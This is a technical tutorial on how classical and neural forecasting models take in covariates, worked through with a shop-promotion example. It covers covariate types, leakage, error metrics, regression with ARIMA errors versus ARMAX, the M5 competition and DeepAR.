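# How neural time-series forecasters take in covariates

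## What is a covariate, and when is its value known?

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past values, recorded at regular intervals. Shops forecast daily sales to decide how much stock to order, and grid operators forecast hourly electricity demand to decide which power stations to run. The series to be predicted is the target. A covariate, which many authors call an exogenous variable, is any other variable given to the model to help predict the target. A shop might use prices and promotions as covariates, and a grid operator might use the weather. The model does not have to predict the covariates.

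Covariates matter a great deal in practice, but for years the standard tests of forecasting models left them out. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks from retail, energy, health and other fields, 46 of them with covariates. None of the eight earlier general benchmarks in the paper's comparison included a task with covariates.

### Past-only, known-future and static covariates

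Covariates differ in when their values become available, relative to the moment at which the forecaster issues the forecast.

A past-only covariate has values only up to the time the forecast is made. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of foot traffic in retail, where a shop has yesterday's visitor count but not next week's. When forecasting a solar plant's output, *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) treats irradiance, temperature, humidity and wind readings from the plant's own sensors as past-only. Such series can still help, since a drop in visitors this week may well mean weaker sales next week.

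A known-future covariate also has values for the period being forecast. Some come from the calendar, such as weekdays and public holidays, and others from the shop's own decisions, such as prices, promotions and opening days. Grid operators publish forecasts of the next day's electricity demand and wind and solar generation. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) give these forecasts to their model when it predicts German power prices. The operators' forecasts may turn out wrong, but they still count as known-future because they are available when the model makes its prediction.

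A static covariate, such as a shop's location, a product's category or a solar plant's capacity, does not change over time. A single dataset can include all three types of covariate. For example, fev-bench has one past-only series (the number of customers), five known-future series and ten static properties for each of 1,115 stores of the drugstore chain Rossmann.

The same physical quantity can belong to two types. *Covariates*, a guide to the open-source Python forecasting library Darts, lists measured temperature as a past covariate and forecast temperature as a future one. Its rule of thumb is that a series known in advance can be used as either type, while any other series can only be a past covariate. Models differ in which types they accept, and the names for the types also vary. Lim and colleagues call past-only covariates "observed inputs" and known-future ones "known inputs", and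 Nixtla, the company behind the NeuralForecast library, calls them historical and future exogenous variables.

### The forecasting problem as a formula

Let y be the target, x the past-only covariates, z the known-future covariates and s the static ones. Let T be the last time step with an observation. A forecasting model is then a function f that computes

ŷ(T+1..T+H) = f( y(1..T), x(1..T), z(1..T+H), s )

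where the hat on y marks a prediction. Every time-dependent input stops at T except z, which runs on to T+H. Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters: Meyer and colleagues use x and z as here, and Lim and colleagues use them the other way round.

The horizon, H, is the number of future steps that the model predicts. It is 48 days in the daily Rossmann task and typically 168 hours, or a week, for hourly electricity demand. Most neural models read only the last L steps before the forecast, called the context window. The smaller t0 model accepts at most 8,192 steps, which is about eleven months of hourly data or 22 years of daily data. The window's length matters for covariates because it limits which past values the model can use. With a 28-day window, a forecast for this Christmas can't use the shop's sales from last Christmas. The model must have learned the effect of Christmas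 in training, and it needs a holiday covariate to mark the date.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

A model can produce H future values in two ways. In a recursive forecast, the model predicts one step, takes that prediction as input as if it were an observation, and repeats until it reaches the horizon. In a direct forecast, the model produces all H values from the observed data, without using predictions as inputs.

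Recursive and direct models need different covariate values. To predict T+1, a recursive model needs y(T), x(T) and z(T+1), all of which are available. To predict T+2, it needs y(T+1), for which it substitutes its own prediction, and z(T+2), which is available by definition. It also needs x(T+1), tomorrow's footfall, which is not yet known and which the model does not predict. Lim and colleagues' main criticism of the recursive approach is that it assumes the values of every variable except the target are known over the whole forecast period. A direct model avoids this problem because it uses past-only covariates only up to T.

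Many current models combine direct and recursive forecasting. The neural networks in Darts predict a fixed block of steps directly, then continue block by block for longer forecasts. A model that takes footfall as an input and predicts 7 days at a time needs no future footfall for a 7-day forecast, but a 14-day forecast requires footfall for the first 7 days, which has not been counted yet.

Recursion also lets errors build up, because a mistake at the first step becomes an input to the second. From this comes a textbook rule that recursive forecasts have high bias (a misfit that more data would not cure) and low variance (little change in the fitted model from one training sample to another), with direct forecasts the reverse. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that the rule does not hold in general. Take a linear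 one-step model:

ŷ(t+1) = b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1)

Applying it twice gives

ŷ(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)·y(t) + b₁b₂·y(t−1)

A direct two-step model would have two free coefficients in those places. Some b₁ and b₂ reproduce any pair of values for these coefficients, because solving for b₁ gives a cubic equation, which always has a real root. The two linear models can therefore express the same forecasts, although training on one-step errors may not find the values that are best two steps ahead. For nonlinear models, the comparison can go either way. Green and colleagues trained very small networks to predict two steps ahead on a standard energy dataset, with 50 random starts for each method. The recursive networks had lower error and higher variance, both contrary to the rule. Two steps is a short horizon, though, so the test is weak evidence about a 48-day horizon.

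### Local and global models

A local model learns from one series. Classical methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors, are usually local, so a chain with 1,115 stores fits 1,115 models. A global model learns one set of parameters from many series, and most neural forecasters are global. Pretrained forecasters learn from many unrelated datasets. For the smaller t0 model, Meyer and colleagues drew the real training data from a collection of 89 datasets, in fields from energy to healthcare, and added millions of synthetic series.

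Static covariates are useful only to global models. A shop's location never changes within one series, so a local model cannot separate its effect from the shop's average level. Location does vary across a thousand shops, so a global model can learn that city-centre shops respond differently to a holiday. Global models also have an advantage with rare events. If a shop has run two promotions, a local model has only those two examples to learn from, whereas a global model can also use the promotions of every other shop in the chain.

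### When the future covariate has no value yet

The formula treats z as known, but tomorrow's actual temperature isn't known when the forecast is made. In the section *9.3 Forecasting* of their forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos suggest either building a separate model for the covariate or assuming future values for it.

An assumed covariate value gives a conditional forecast. For example, "If we cut the price by 10%, we will sell 130 units" does not predict whether the price will be cut. The textbook's section *5.6 Forecasting with regression* calls this scenario-based forecasting. It also separates ex ante forecasts, which use only what is available in advance, from ex post forecasts, which use the covariate values that later occurred. The two are the same for calendar variables but differ for weather, where the gap between their errors measures the accuracy lost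 by not knowing the weather in advance. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) similarly runs experiments with future covariates either known exactly or supplied as noisy forecasts.

Predicting the covariate first gives a forecast in two stages. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) examines three such pipelines, which predict electricity load from air temperature, wind power from wind speed, and shop sales from customer count. Each uses the predicted covariate in place of z. Darts deliberately leaves the first stage to its users to avoid adding a hidden modelling step.

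The two kinds of forecast should also differ in how uncertain they are. If a utility forecasts demand on the assumption that tomorrow will be 5°C, the spread of that forecast covers only the variation in demand at 5°C. If the temperature could just as well be 2°C or 8°C, a forecast that doesn't assume a temperature should average over those possibilities as well, so its range will be wider.

### Leakage

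Leakage means building or testing a model with information that the forecaster would not have had at the time. Weather data is the usual source. Archives hold the measured temperature for every past hour, so it is easy to use that series in place of z when training a demand model. The model then learns to rely heavily on the exact temperature of the hour it is predicting. In use, it receives a weather forecast that may be several degrees off and gives it too much weight. If the tests also used measured temperatures, their results overstate the model's accuracy. Training on archived weather forecasts avoids this problem, provided each is the version that existed when the demand forecast was due.

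Even archived forecasts can leak information that was unavailable at prediction time. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, matched the timestamps of 128,656 forecast runs to the closing times of two British electricity auctions. Archives label a run by the hour its weather model started, but the results come out hours later. A query for "the latest run issued before the auction closed" therefore often returns a run that traders could not yet have seen. For six of the ten weather-model configurations, it returned such a run on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions.

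The American GFS weather model shows how easy this is to miss. Its 06:00 UTC run typically comes out at about 09:36 UTC, and the day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 British clock time. In winter, British time matches UTC, so the run typically arrives about 14 minutes before the auction closes. In summer, British clocks are an hour ahead, so the auction closes at 08:50 UTC, before the run is out. The same query therefore leaks on 99.8% of days in summer, against 0.6% in winter. A researcher can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the leaked runs changed the apparent accuracy of the inputs by anywhere from −9% to +24%.

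Summaries of recent conditions can cause a similar problem. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), on predicting power cuts from the weather, notes that researchers usually join such covariates to the target by date. If a forecast is made three days ahead, a seven-day rainfall total ending on the target day includes three days of rain that has not yet fallen. With a longer lead time, more of the total comes from the future. Software that aligns covariates and target by time, such as Darts, cannot catch this problem because the dates match.

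### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome over n predicted values:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |y − ŷ|

If a shop forecasts sales of 100 units on each of two days and sells 90 and 130, the errors are 10 and 30 units and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 20 units. To compare shops of different sizes, researchers often divide the MAE by the average size of the change in the shop's own history from one season to the next, for example from each Monday to the following Monday. The result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

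Many models predict quantiles instead of a single value. The 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's sales is the level that sales should stay below nine times in ten. Quantile loss scores such a forecast, and for quantile level q it is

loss = 2 · max{ q·(y − ŷ), (1 − q)·(ŷ − y) }

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 100 and the shop sells 120, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. If it sells 80, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. The loss is nine times as large when sales exceed the forecast as when they fall short by the same size, which pushes the model to set the 0.9 quantile high. At q = 0.5 the loss equals the absolute error. Shchur and colleagues add up the loss over the levels 0.1 to 0.9 and scale it as in the MASE.

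The fev-bench skill score compares a model with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier. For each task, fev-bench divides the model's error by this baseline's error. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks and subtracts it from 1. A model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another has ratios of 0.5 and 2, a geometric mean of 1 and a skill score of 0. A perfect forecaster would score 100%, and a model worse than the baseline scores below zero. If a skill score rises from 40% to 47%, the error falls from 60% to 53% of the baseline's, a cut of about 12%, not 7%.

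### A shop with one planned promotion

A shop sells 100 units on a normal day, and a promotion adds 40 on the day it runs. Sales also rise above or fall below these levels for unrecorded reasons, and half of any such deviation carries over to the next day. The promotion's 40 units do not carry over. If the shop sold 150 units on a promotion day, the unexplained deviation would be 10, and 5 of those units would carry over to the next day. New deviations can arise on any day, and the forecaster expects them to average zero.

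Today the shop sold 112 units without a promotion. It has planned a promotion for the day after tomorrow. The forecaster has to predict sales for the next three days, so the horizon H is 3. The only covariate, z, is known-future and equals 1 on promotion days and 0 otherwise.

| Day | Promotion (z) | Sales (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Today (T) | 0 | 112 |
| T+1 | 0 | ? |
| T+2 | 1 | ? |
| T+3 | 0 | ? |

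## How do classical models turn covariates into coefficients?

A regression model multiplies each covariate by a number called its coefficient. In the shop example the promotion's coefficient is 40, so the model adds 40 units on a promotion day and nothing on other days. High sales today also tend to be followed by high sales tomorrow, and the model has to combine this carry-over with the effect of the promotion. Classical models do this in two main ways, which can give different forecasts from the same coefficients.

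### Regression with ARIMA errors

Ordinary regression assumes that its errors, the gaps between actual sales and the regression's predictions, are unrelated from one day to the next. Regression with ARIMA errors drops this assumption and treats the errors as a time series of their own. With one covariate, and errors that depend only on the previous day's error, the model is

y(t) = β₀ + β·z(t) + n(t)

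n(t) = φ·n(t−1) + e(t)

β₀ is the normal level of sales, β is the promotion's effect, and n(t) is the day's deviation from what the regression predicts. φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next day, and e(t) is the new, unpredictable part. The general version has more covariates and lets n(t) depend on several earlier values of n and e. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call it dynamic regression, though Hamaker and Mulder (2026) warn in *Dynamic regression* that other writers use the name for other models.

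The shop's sales follow these equations exactly, with β₀ = 100, β = 40 and φ = 0.5. Today's sales of 112 are 12 above normal, and that difference halves every day.

| Day | Regression part | Remaining deviation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| T+2 | 140 | 3 | 143 |
| T+3 | 100 | 1.5 | 101.5 |

The promotion affects T+2 and no other day.

### ARMAX

The other model, ARMAX, puts yesterday's sales directly into the equation alongside the covariate:

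y(t) = c + β·z(t) + φ·y(t−1) + e(t)

With φ = 0.5, the constant c has to be 50, because a normal day then gives 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. The three forecasts are

T+1: 50 + 0 + 0.5 × 112 = 106

T+2: 50 + 40 + 0.5 × 106 = 143

T+3: 50 + 0 + 0.5 × 143 = 121.5

On the last day, ARMAX predicts 20 units more than regression with ARIMA errors. ARMAX carries over half of the previous day's sales, whatever caused them, and the 143 sales at T+2 include 40 from the promotion. The difference would be 10 units the day after, then 5, and so on.

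If the shop makes the promotion permanent, regression with ARIMA errors adds 40 units every day. ARMAX adds 40 on the first day, 60 on the second, 70 on the third, and approaches 80, which is β/(1 − φ) = 40/0.5. The coefficient is 40 in both equations, but it measures what a promotion adds to sales only in the regression. In *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010), Rob Hyndman prefers regression with ARIMA errors for this reason. In ARMAX, β is the effect of the covariate given the previous values of the target, which Hyndman calls "hardly intuitive".

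Simple algebra connects the two models. Yesterday's deviation is yesterday's sales minus what the regression predicted, so n(t−1) = y(t−1) − 100 − 40·z(t−1). Putting that into the regression model gives

y(t) = 50 + 0.5·y(t−1) + 40·z(t) − 20·z(t−1) + e(t)

This is the ARMAX equation with one extra term, which subtracts the 20 units that ARMAX would wrongly carry over from yesterday's promotion. Hamaker and Mulder point out two cases where the extra term makes no difference. If there is no carry-over, φ is zero and the term vanishes. If the covariate is time or a polynomial in time, yesterday's value is a fixed function of today's, and the other coefficients absorb the term.

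Hyndman sees little difference between the models for forecasting, and MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* reaches the same conclusion. Both judgements are about models fitted to data, and fitting does narrow the gap. Suppose the shop runs promotions at random on one day in ten and its ordinary deviations have a standard deviation of 10 units. An ARMAX model fitted to a long record of these sales would estimate φ at about 0.2 rather than 0.5, a compromise between deviations that carry over and promotions that don't. It would forecast about 102, 140 and 107. The forecast for the last day is closer than 121.5, but the forecasts for the first two days are worse. The choice of model matters more for a covariate that switches on and off with large effects, as promotions do, than for a smooth one.

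Software adds to the confusion because function names do not reliably match the models they fit. Hyndman noted that R's arima() function fits a regression with ARIMA errors when it receives covariates, while arimax(), in another R package, fits a transfer function model rather than an ARIMAX model. Fourteen years later, R-bloggers published *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024). A user can find out which model a program fits by making the same forecast with and without a one-day promotion. If the model has no lagged covariates but the forecasts for later days differ, the promotion's effect is carrying over.

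### Lagged covariates and transfer functions

Some effects really do last. A television campaign may bring in customers for weeks, and a discount may lead people to stock up and buy less the week after. A regression can describe such effects with lagged covariates, meaning earlier values of the covariate, each with its own coefficient:

y(t) = β₀ + γ₀·z(t) + γ₁·z(t−1) + … + γₖ·z(t−k) + n(t)

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos work through an example in *Lagged predictors*, a section of their textbook. An American insurance company recorded its television advertising and the number of quotations it gave over 40 months. They fitted models with advertising from the current month only and from one, two and three earlier months as well. To choose between them they used the AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient, with a stronger penalty when data are few. Lower is better,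 and the scores were 68.5, 60.0, 62.8 and 65.5. The model with one earlier month won, and its fitted form is

quotations(t) = 2.039 + 1.256·advertising(t) + 0.162·advertising(t−1) + n(t)

In the units of the textbook's data, one extra unit of advertising in a single month brings 1.256 more quotations that month and 0.162 more the next. An extra unit every month brings the sum of the two, about 1.42 more quotations a month, from the second month on.

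Lags also affect which future covariate values a forecast needs. If sales depend on footfall three days earlier and not on more recent footfall, a three-day forecast needs no future footfall. A regression can therefore use a past-only covariate if the covariate's shortest lag is at least as long as the forecast horizon.

The correlation between the target and the covariate at each lag is a misleading guide to which lags to include. As Hamaker and Mulder explain, sunshine today resembles sunshine yesterday, so mood today may correlate with yesterday's sunshine even if only today's has any effect.

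A long-lasting effect needs many lagged coefficients, and a transfer function replaces them with a few. Its notation uses the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that B·z(t) = z(t−1). Leaving out constants, ARMAX is

y(t) = [β / (1 − φB)]·z(t) + [1 / (1 − φB)]·e(t)

Dividing by 1 − 0.5B is the same as multiplying by 1 + 0.5B + 0.25B² + …, which produces the promotion's 40, 20, 10 pattern. In ARMAX, the covariate and the noise share this denominator, so a promotion's effect must fade at the same rate as ordinary deviations. In regression with ARIMA errors, only the noise e(t) has a denominator. A transfer function model gives the covariate its own denominator, which would be 1 − 0.2B if a fifth of the promotion's effect carried over each day, while ordinary deviations still faded by half.

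| Model | Extra units from a one-day promotion, by day | A permanent promotion eventually adds | Forecast for T+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with ARIMA errors | 40, 0, 0 | 40 | 101.5 |
| Transfer function, one fifth carried over | 40, 8, 1.6 | 50 | 109.5 |
| ARMAX | 40, 20, 10 | 80 | 121.5 |

These models all assume that the covariate may affect the target but not the reverse. *Dynamic regression models*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, states that "y is not allowed to influence x". Shops often break this rule by discounting when sales are weak. Promotions then tend to coincide with bad weeks, and their coefficient comes out too low. This bias does less harm to a forecast if the shop keeps its usual habits, because promotions will still coincide with bad weeks. But it distorts the answer to "What would we sell if we ran a promotion next Tuesday?" Hamaker and Mulder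 discuss a similar problem for a man who wants to know whether cycling improves his mood. They suggest including variables that affect both, such as the weather and his energy level, or choosing his cycling days at random.

### How the coefficients are estimated

Least squares estimates β by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. This model has two kinds of error, the carried-over deviations n and the new shocks e. *Estimation*, another section of the textbook, recommends minimising the squares of e. Ordinary regression minimises the squares of n, which wastes information and usually makes covariates look more significant than they are.

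If the shop sells 112 units on a day with no promotion, half of that day's deviation from the normal level of 100 carries over, so the shop would expect to sell 106 the next day without a promotion. If it runs a promotion that day and sells 148, the better estimate of the promotion's effect from this pair of days is 42 units, rather than the 48 given by comparing sales with the normal level. Minimising the squares of e makes this correction on every day of the record.

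The carry-over rate φ is also unknown, so software estimates it together with β, usually by maximum likelihood. It searches for the values that make the observed series most probable. The lecture notes *Regression with Time Series Errors, Unit Root Tests, Spurious Correlations, and Prewhitening* write the model for the whole series at once as

Y ~ N(Xβ, Σ)

Y is the list of all observed sales, X is a table of the covariates, and Σ holds the covariances between the errors of different days. In the shop, errors on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, errors two days apart 0.25, and so on. The search jointly adjusts β, which sets each day's average, and φ and the noise variance, which set Σ. Hamaker and Mulder describe another way to compute the likelihood, the Kalman filter, which goes through the series step by step and updates its estimate of the current deviation. The filter needs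 a starting value for the time before the record began, and in a short series the choice can affect the result.

All of this assumes that the series are stationary, which roughly means that their average level and variability do not change over time. Two series that drift upwards for unrelated reasons will look related in a regression. The usual remedy is differencing (the "I", for "integrated", in ARIMA), which replaces each value with its change since the previous step. Differencing has to apply to the covariates as well as the target. The shop's promotion variable becomes +1 on the day a promotion starts, −1 on the day after it ends and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is still 40, which is now the jump in sales when a promotion starts and the drop when it ends.

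### Curves, seasons and Prophet

A coefficient describes a straight-line effect, but the modeller can capture curves by adding transformed covariates. The New Mexico slides model daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria using temperature, the square of temperature and an indicator for weekdays. Demand rises on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning, and the squared term lets the regression fit that U shape. The fitted coefficients are −7.947 for temperature, 0.1865 for its square and 31.825 for weekdays. They imply that demand is lowest when the day's maximum temperature is about 21°C, and that a weekday adds about as much demand as a rise from 21°C to 34°C. The model's errors still show a pattern, so its uncertainty ranges may be unreliable, but the fitted temperature effect is easy to check.

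Taking the logarithm of sales makes effects proportional. A coefficient of 0.336 on a promotion then means the promotion multiplies sales by e^0.336, or about 1.4. That suits a chain whose shops sell very different amounts, since 40 extra units would be a large increase in one shop and a negligible one in another.

Covariates can also represent seasonal patterns. Instead of one indicator for each of 52 weeks, the modeller adds pairs of sine and cosine waves, called Fourier terms, that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. The slides use 13 pairs for weekly American petrol data. The seasonal pattern is smooth with a few pairs and can become more jagged as pairs are added. For monthly spending in Australian cafés and restaurants, the AICc improved from −615 with one pair to −918 with six. Fourier terms are always known in advance, but using them assumes that the seasonal pattern keeps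 the same shape every year.

Prophet, an open-source library that Facebook released in 2017, builds its whole model out of terms like these:

y(t) = trend(t) + seasons(t) + holidays(t) + β·z(t) + e(t)

Prophet models the trend as a line that can change slope at certain dates, the seasons as Fourier terms, and each holiday with its own coefficient. Users can add other covariates, called extra regressors, but must supply their values for the whole forecast horizon. A regressor's effect can be a fixed amount or scale with the trend. Prophet starts with a prior, an initial assumption that each coefficient is probably near zero, which keeps a covariate with little evidence behind it from getting a large coefficient.

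Prophet treats the errors e(t) as unrelated from day to day, so it has no carry-over. If it learned the shop's normal level and promotion effect exactly, it would forecast 100, 140 and 100 even though today's sales were 12 above normal. Leaving out that difference hardly matters for a forecast a year ahead, but for tomorrow's delivery it discards the most useful recent information.

*Forecasting With Exogenous Regressors*, a guide to Salesforce's Merlion library, gives two reasons for a retailer not to predict its markdowns as a target alongside sales. The retailer already controls its future markdowns, and it may want to see how changing them would change sales.

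### Regression on a table of features

The models so far have fixed forms. A more flexible approach is to turn the series into a table with one row per time step and fit any regression method to it. The columns, or features, hold whatever might help predict that row's target, such as earlier sales, covariate values, the weekday, or the shop's location. For the shop's three forecast days, the table could look like this, with the forecasts computed with the equation derived above, y(t) = 50 + 0.5·y(t−1) + 40·z(t) − 20·z(t−1).

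| Day | Sales the day before | Promotion today | Promotion yesterday | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| T+2 | 106 | 1 | 0 | 143 |
| T+3 | 143 | 0 | 1 | 101.5 |

Without the "promotion yesterday" column, the regression becomes ARMAX and cannot correct for the promotion that inflated yesterday's 143 sales. The choice of columns matters as much here as the choice between equations did before.

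The 106 and 143 in the second column are themselves forecasts, so this table produces a recursive forecast. A modeller who wants direct forecasts can either restrict the sales inputs to values from at least H days earlier or train a separate model for each part of the horizon. The user has to supply known-future covariates. In the example in Nixtla's *Exogenous features*, a guide to its MLForecast library, the user merges prices into the training data, then passes a price list for the forecast period when asking for predictions.

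The usual regression method for such tables today is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits the rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a promotion today?" and "Is it a Saturday?", and predicts one number for each resulting group. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. LightGBM and XGBoost are two common implementations.

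Trees find interactions by themselves. If promotions work twice as well on Saturdays, a tree can split on promotion and then on Saturday. A linear regression would need a column that equals 1 only on Saturdays with a promotion, which somebody would have to think to add. But trees do badly with smooth relationships. A tree has to approximate the simple slope of the shop's 0.5 carry-over with a series of steps, which takes many splits and plenty of data.

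### The M5 competition

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the best-known large test of covariates in retail forecasting, the M5 competition of 2020. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American stores, or 30,490 product-store series. Entrants also received weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits. These covariates covered the 28 days to be forecast as well as the past. The organisers scored forecasts for each product in each store and for totals at eleven higher levels, up to total sales across all ten stores. They gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales.

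YeonJun Im won with an error 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing fitted to each product-store series. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on groups of series, such as one store or one department in a store, and averaged six of them for each forecast. Half the models were recursive. Their features were past sales, prices, promotions, events, calendar variables and the identities of the product and store. Four of the five winning teams used LightGBM. The third-placed team used 43 recurrent neural networks with about 100 features of the same kind and came within about three percentage points of the winner.

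Matthias Anderer's second-placed entry put covariates and past sales into separate models. Its LightGBM models used only calendar and price features. A neural network, N-BEATS, forecast the higher-level totals from past sales alone, and Anderer scaled the LightGBM forecasts to follow those totals. The entry's error was 21.3% below the benchmark's, so this combination of simple models did nearly as well as models that received all the inputs.

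M5 made boosted trees a standard choice in retail, but it doesn't show how much covariates helped, because the winning models also learned from many series together and were carefully tuned. Using trees with covariates was clearly not enough, since only 415 of 5,507 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark even though LightGBM dominated the public discussion. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40% on average for Walmart's overall sales, but by only about 3% for individual products, whether by store, by state or overall. A store manager who orders each product separately would therefore have seen much less improvement.

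### What coefficients cost

Coefficients are useful because people can interpret and question them. A regression with ARIMA errors on American data gives income growth a coefficient of 0.20, meaning that consumer spending grows about 0.2 percentage points faster in a quarter when incomes grow one point faster. The standard error of 0.05 shows how uncertain that estimate is. If a promotion gets a negative coefficient, the shop's manager can see that something is wrong before using the forecast. Boosted trees have no such single number, because a promotion's effect depends on all the other features in the row.

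A regression also needs little data. The insurance model estimated six coefficients from 40 monthly observations, far too few for most neural networks. A regression can extrapolate to covariate values outside its training data too. If the shop has only tried discounts of up to 20% and now plans one of 40%, a linear model doubles the effect of the 20% discount. A tree has no split beyond 20%, so it predicts the same sales for both discounts. The linear forecast may be wrong as well, but it at least moves in the right direction.

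With a classical regression, someone has to choose the lags, squared terms and interactions by hand and check them for each new problem. The regression is also normally fitted to just one series, so it has little data on rare events. Pooling several series helps, and one team in the M5 competition came 17th by averaging LightGBM with a single regression fitted to many series. Meyer and colleagues point out that both classical models and boosted trees still need refitting for every new dataset. Some newer systems keep the regression for the covariates and use a pretrained forecaster for the rest of the series.

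Every model in this family that uses a covariate's current value needs its values over the whole forecast horizon. The shop can supply its promotion plan, but a utility has to supply a temperature forecast, and the regression does not account for the error in that forecast.

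## How does a recurrent network read covariates one step at a time?

A recurrent neural network reads a series in order, one time step at a time. At each step it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. It can learn which values to carry forward, including those of covariates, so nobody has to provide a column for each past value that matters, as they would in a table of features.

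*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes the best-known recurrent forecaster, a global model built at Amazon to forecast sales of hundreds of thousands of products, many of them new.

### The recurrence

At each step DeepAR computes

h(t) = g( h(t−1), y(t−1), z(t) )

Here h is the hidden state, y(t−1) is the previous day's sales, z(t) holds the covariates for the day being predicted, and g is the network. The paper instead uses z for the target and x for the covariates. The network uses the same weights at every step. A static covariate is entered as a series with the same value at every step.

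DeepAR's g is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Part of its hidden state is a memory c, which it updates by

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·c̃(t)

The new content c̃(t) comes from the current inputs. The gates f(t) and i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The network keeps the old memory when f(t) is close to 1 and erases it when f(t) is close to 0.

A small output layer then turns h(t) into the parameters of a probability distribution for y(t). For real-valued targets, these are the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. For unit sales, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial, a distribution over whole numbers with mean μ and variance μ + αμ², where α controls how far the variance exceeds the mean.

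Since the mean and the spread both come from the hidden state, a covariate can change both the level of a forecast and its uncertainty. In the regressions of the previous section, a promotion raised the forecast but didn't change the width of its range. On Amazon's weekly sales, DeepAR's range widened in the last quarter of the year and narrowed again afterwards. The older Amazon model in the comparison could only widen its range at a constant rate.

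### What the hidden state has to store

The simplest recurrence for the shop uses the last sale and today's promotion, and stores nothing else:

ŷ(t) = 50 + 0.5·y(t−1) + 40·z(t)

This is ARMAX again, with its forecast of 121.5 for the day after the promotion.

To do better, the network has to store one more number, the level r that sales would have had without any deviation:

r(t) = 100 + 40·z(t)

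ŷ(t) = r(t) + 0.5·( y(t−1) − r(t−1) )

The value r(t−1) is not an input at step t. The network computed it a day earlier and kept it in the hidden state.

| Day | Last sale fed in | r stored the day before | Forecast without r | Forecast with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 112 | 100 | 106 | 106 |
| T+2 | 106 | 100 | 143 | 143 |
| T+3 | 143 | 140 | 121.5 | 101.5 |

At T+3 the network receives a last sale of 143, which is very high for a day without a promotion but ordinary for a day with one. The network can tell the two cases apart only if it has stored r. An LSTM can store r, but it will learn to do so only if the training data contain enough days that follow a promotion. Adding the "promotion yesterday" column from the table of features removes the need to store r.

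### Training on the true sales

In training, the sales for the whole window are already on record. DeepAR therefore receives the true y(t−1) at every step, including the steps it is learning to forecast. If the shop sold 150 units at T+2, the network gets 150 as an input for T+3, whatever it predicted. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of the log-probabilities the network assigns to the actual sales.

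This procedure is called teacher forcing. According to *Forking-Sequences* (2025), Williams and Zipser coined the term, and the method made training more stable by stopping prediction errors from accumulating. The alternative, free running, feeds the network its own predictions during training too. According to *Flipped Classroom* (2022), this slows training because early predictions are poor and each one makes the next input worse.

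Teacher forcing has a drawback called exposure bias. The network learns from true past values but has to forecast from its own imperfect predictions. *Professor Forcing* (2016) reports that when a recurrent network runs on its own output, its hidden states move into a different region from the one they occupied in training.

It is unclear how much this hurts forecasts. Salinas and colleagues saw no ill effects. In preliminary experiments, they also tried scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own predictions into the training inputs, but it slowed training without a significant gain in accuracy. *A Policy Gradient-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Method for Time Series Prediction* (2024) found that teacher forcing did not consistently beat free running on several datasets. Where free running did better, its lead shrank as the forecast horizon grew.

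Exposure bias does not directly affect known-future covariates. The promotion plan for T+3 is the same whether the network received true or predicted sales at T+2, so errors build up only through the target. A covariate such as temperature is an exception if the modeller trains the network on measurements and then gives it forecasts at prediction time.

### Forecasting by sampling

To forecast, DeepAR first reads the history and computes the hidden state for today. It then computes the distribution for T+1, draws one value from it at random, feeds that value back as if it were the actual sale, and computes the distribution for T+2. Repeating this to the end of the horizon gives one possible future, called a sample path. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths for each forecast and computed quantiles from them.

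Suppose that the shop's new deviations have a standard deviation of about 8.7 units, which gives its ordinary day-to-day deviations the 10 units assumed earlier. Three paths might look like this:

| Path | T+1 drawn | T+2 mean | T+2 drawn | T+3 mean | T+3 drawn | Three-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 147.5 | 141 | 100.5 | 97 | 353 |
| B | 98 | 139 | 145 | 102.5 | 108 | 351 |
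| C | 120 | 150 | 158 | 109 | 112 | 390 |

Each path keeps its own history, so high sales on the first day raise the forecast for the second. When one delivery has to cover all three days, the shop needs the distribution of the total. Over many paths, the total has a standard deviation of about 22 units and a 0.9 quantile of about 378. If the shop drew each day independently from the correct distribution for that day, the standard deviation would be only 16 and the 0.9 quantile about 371, so a shop ordering at that quantile would order seven units too few.

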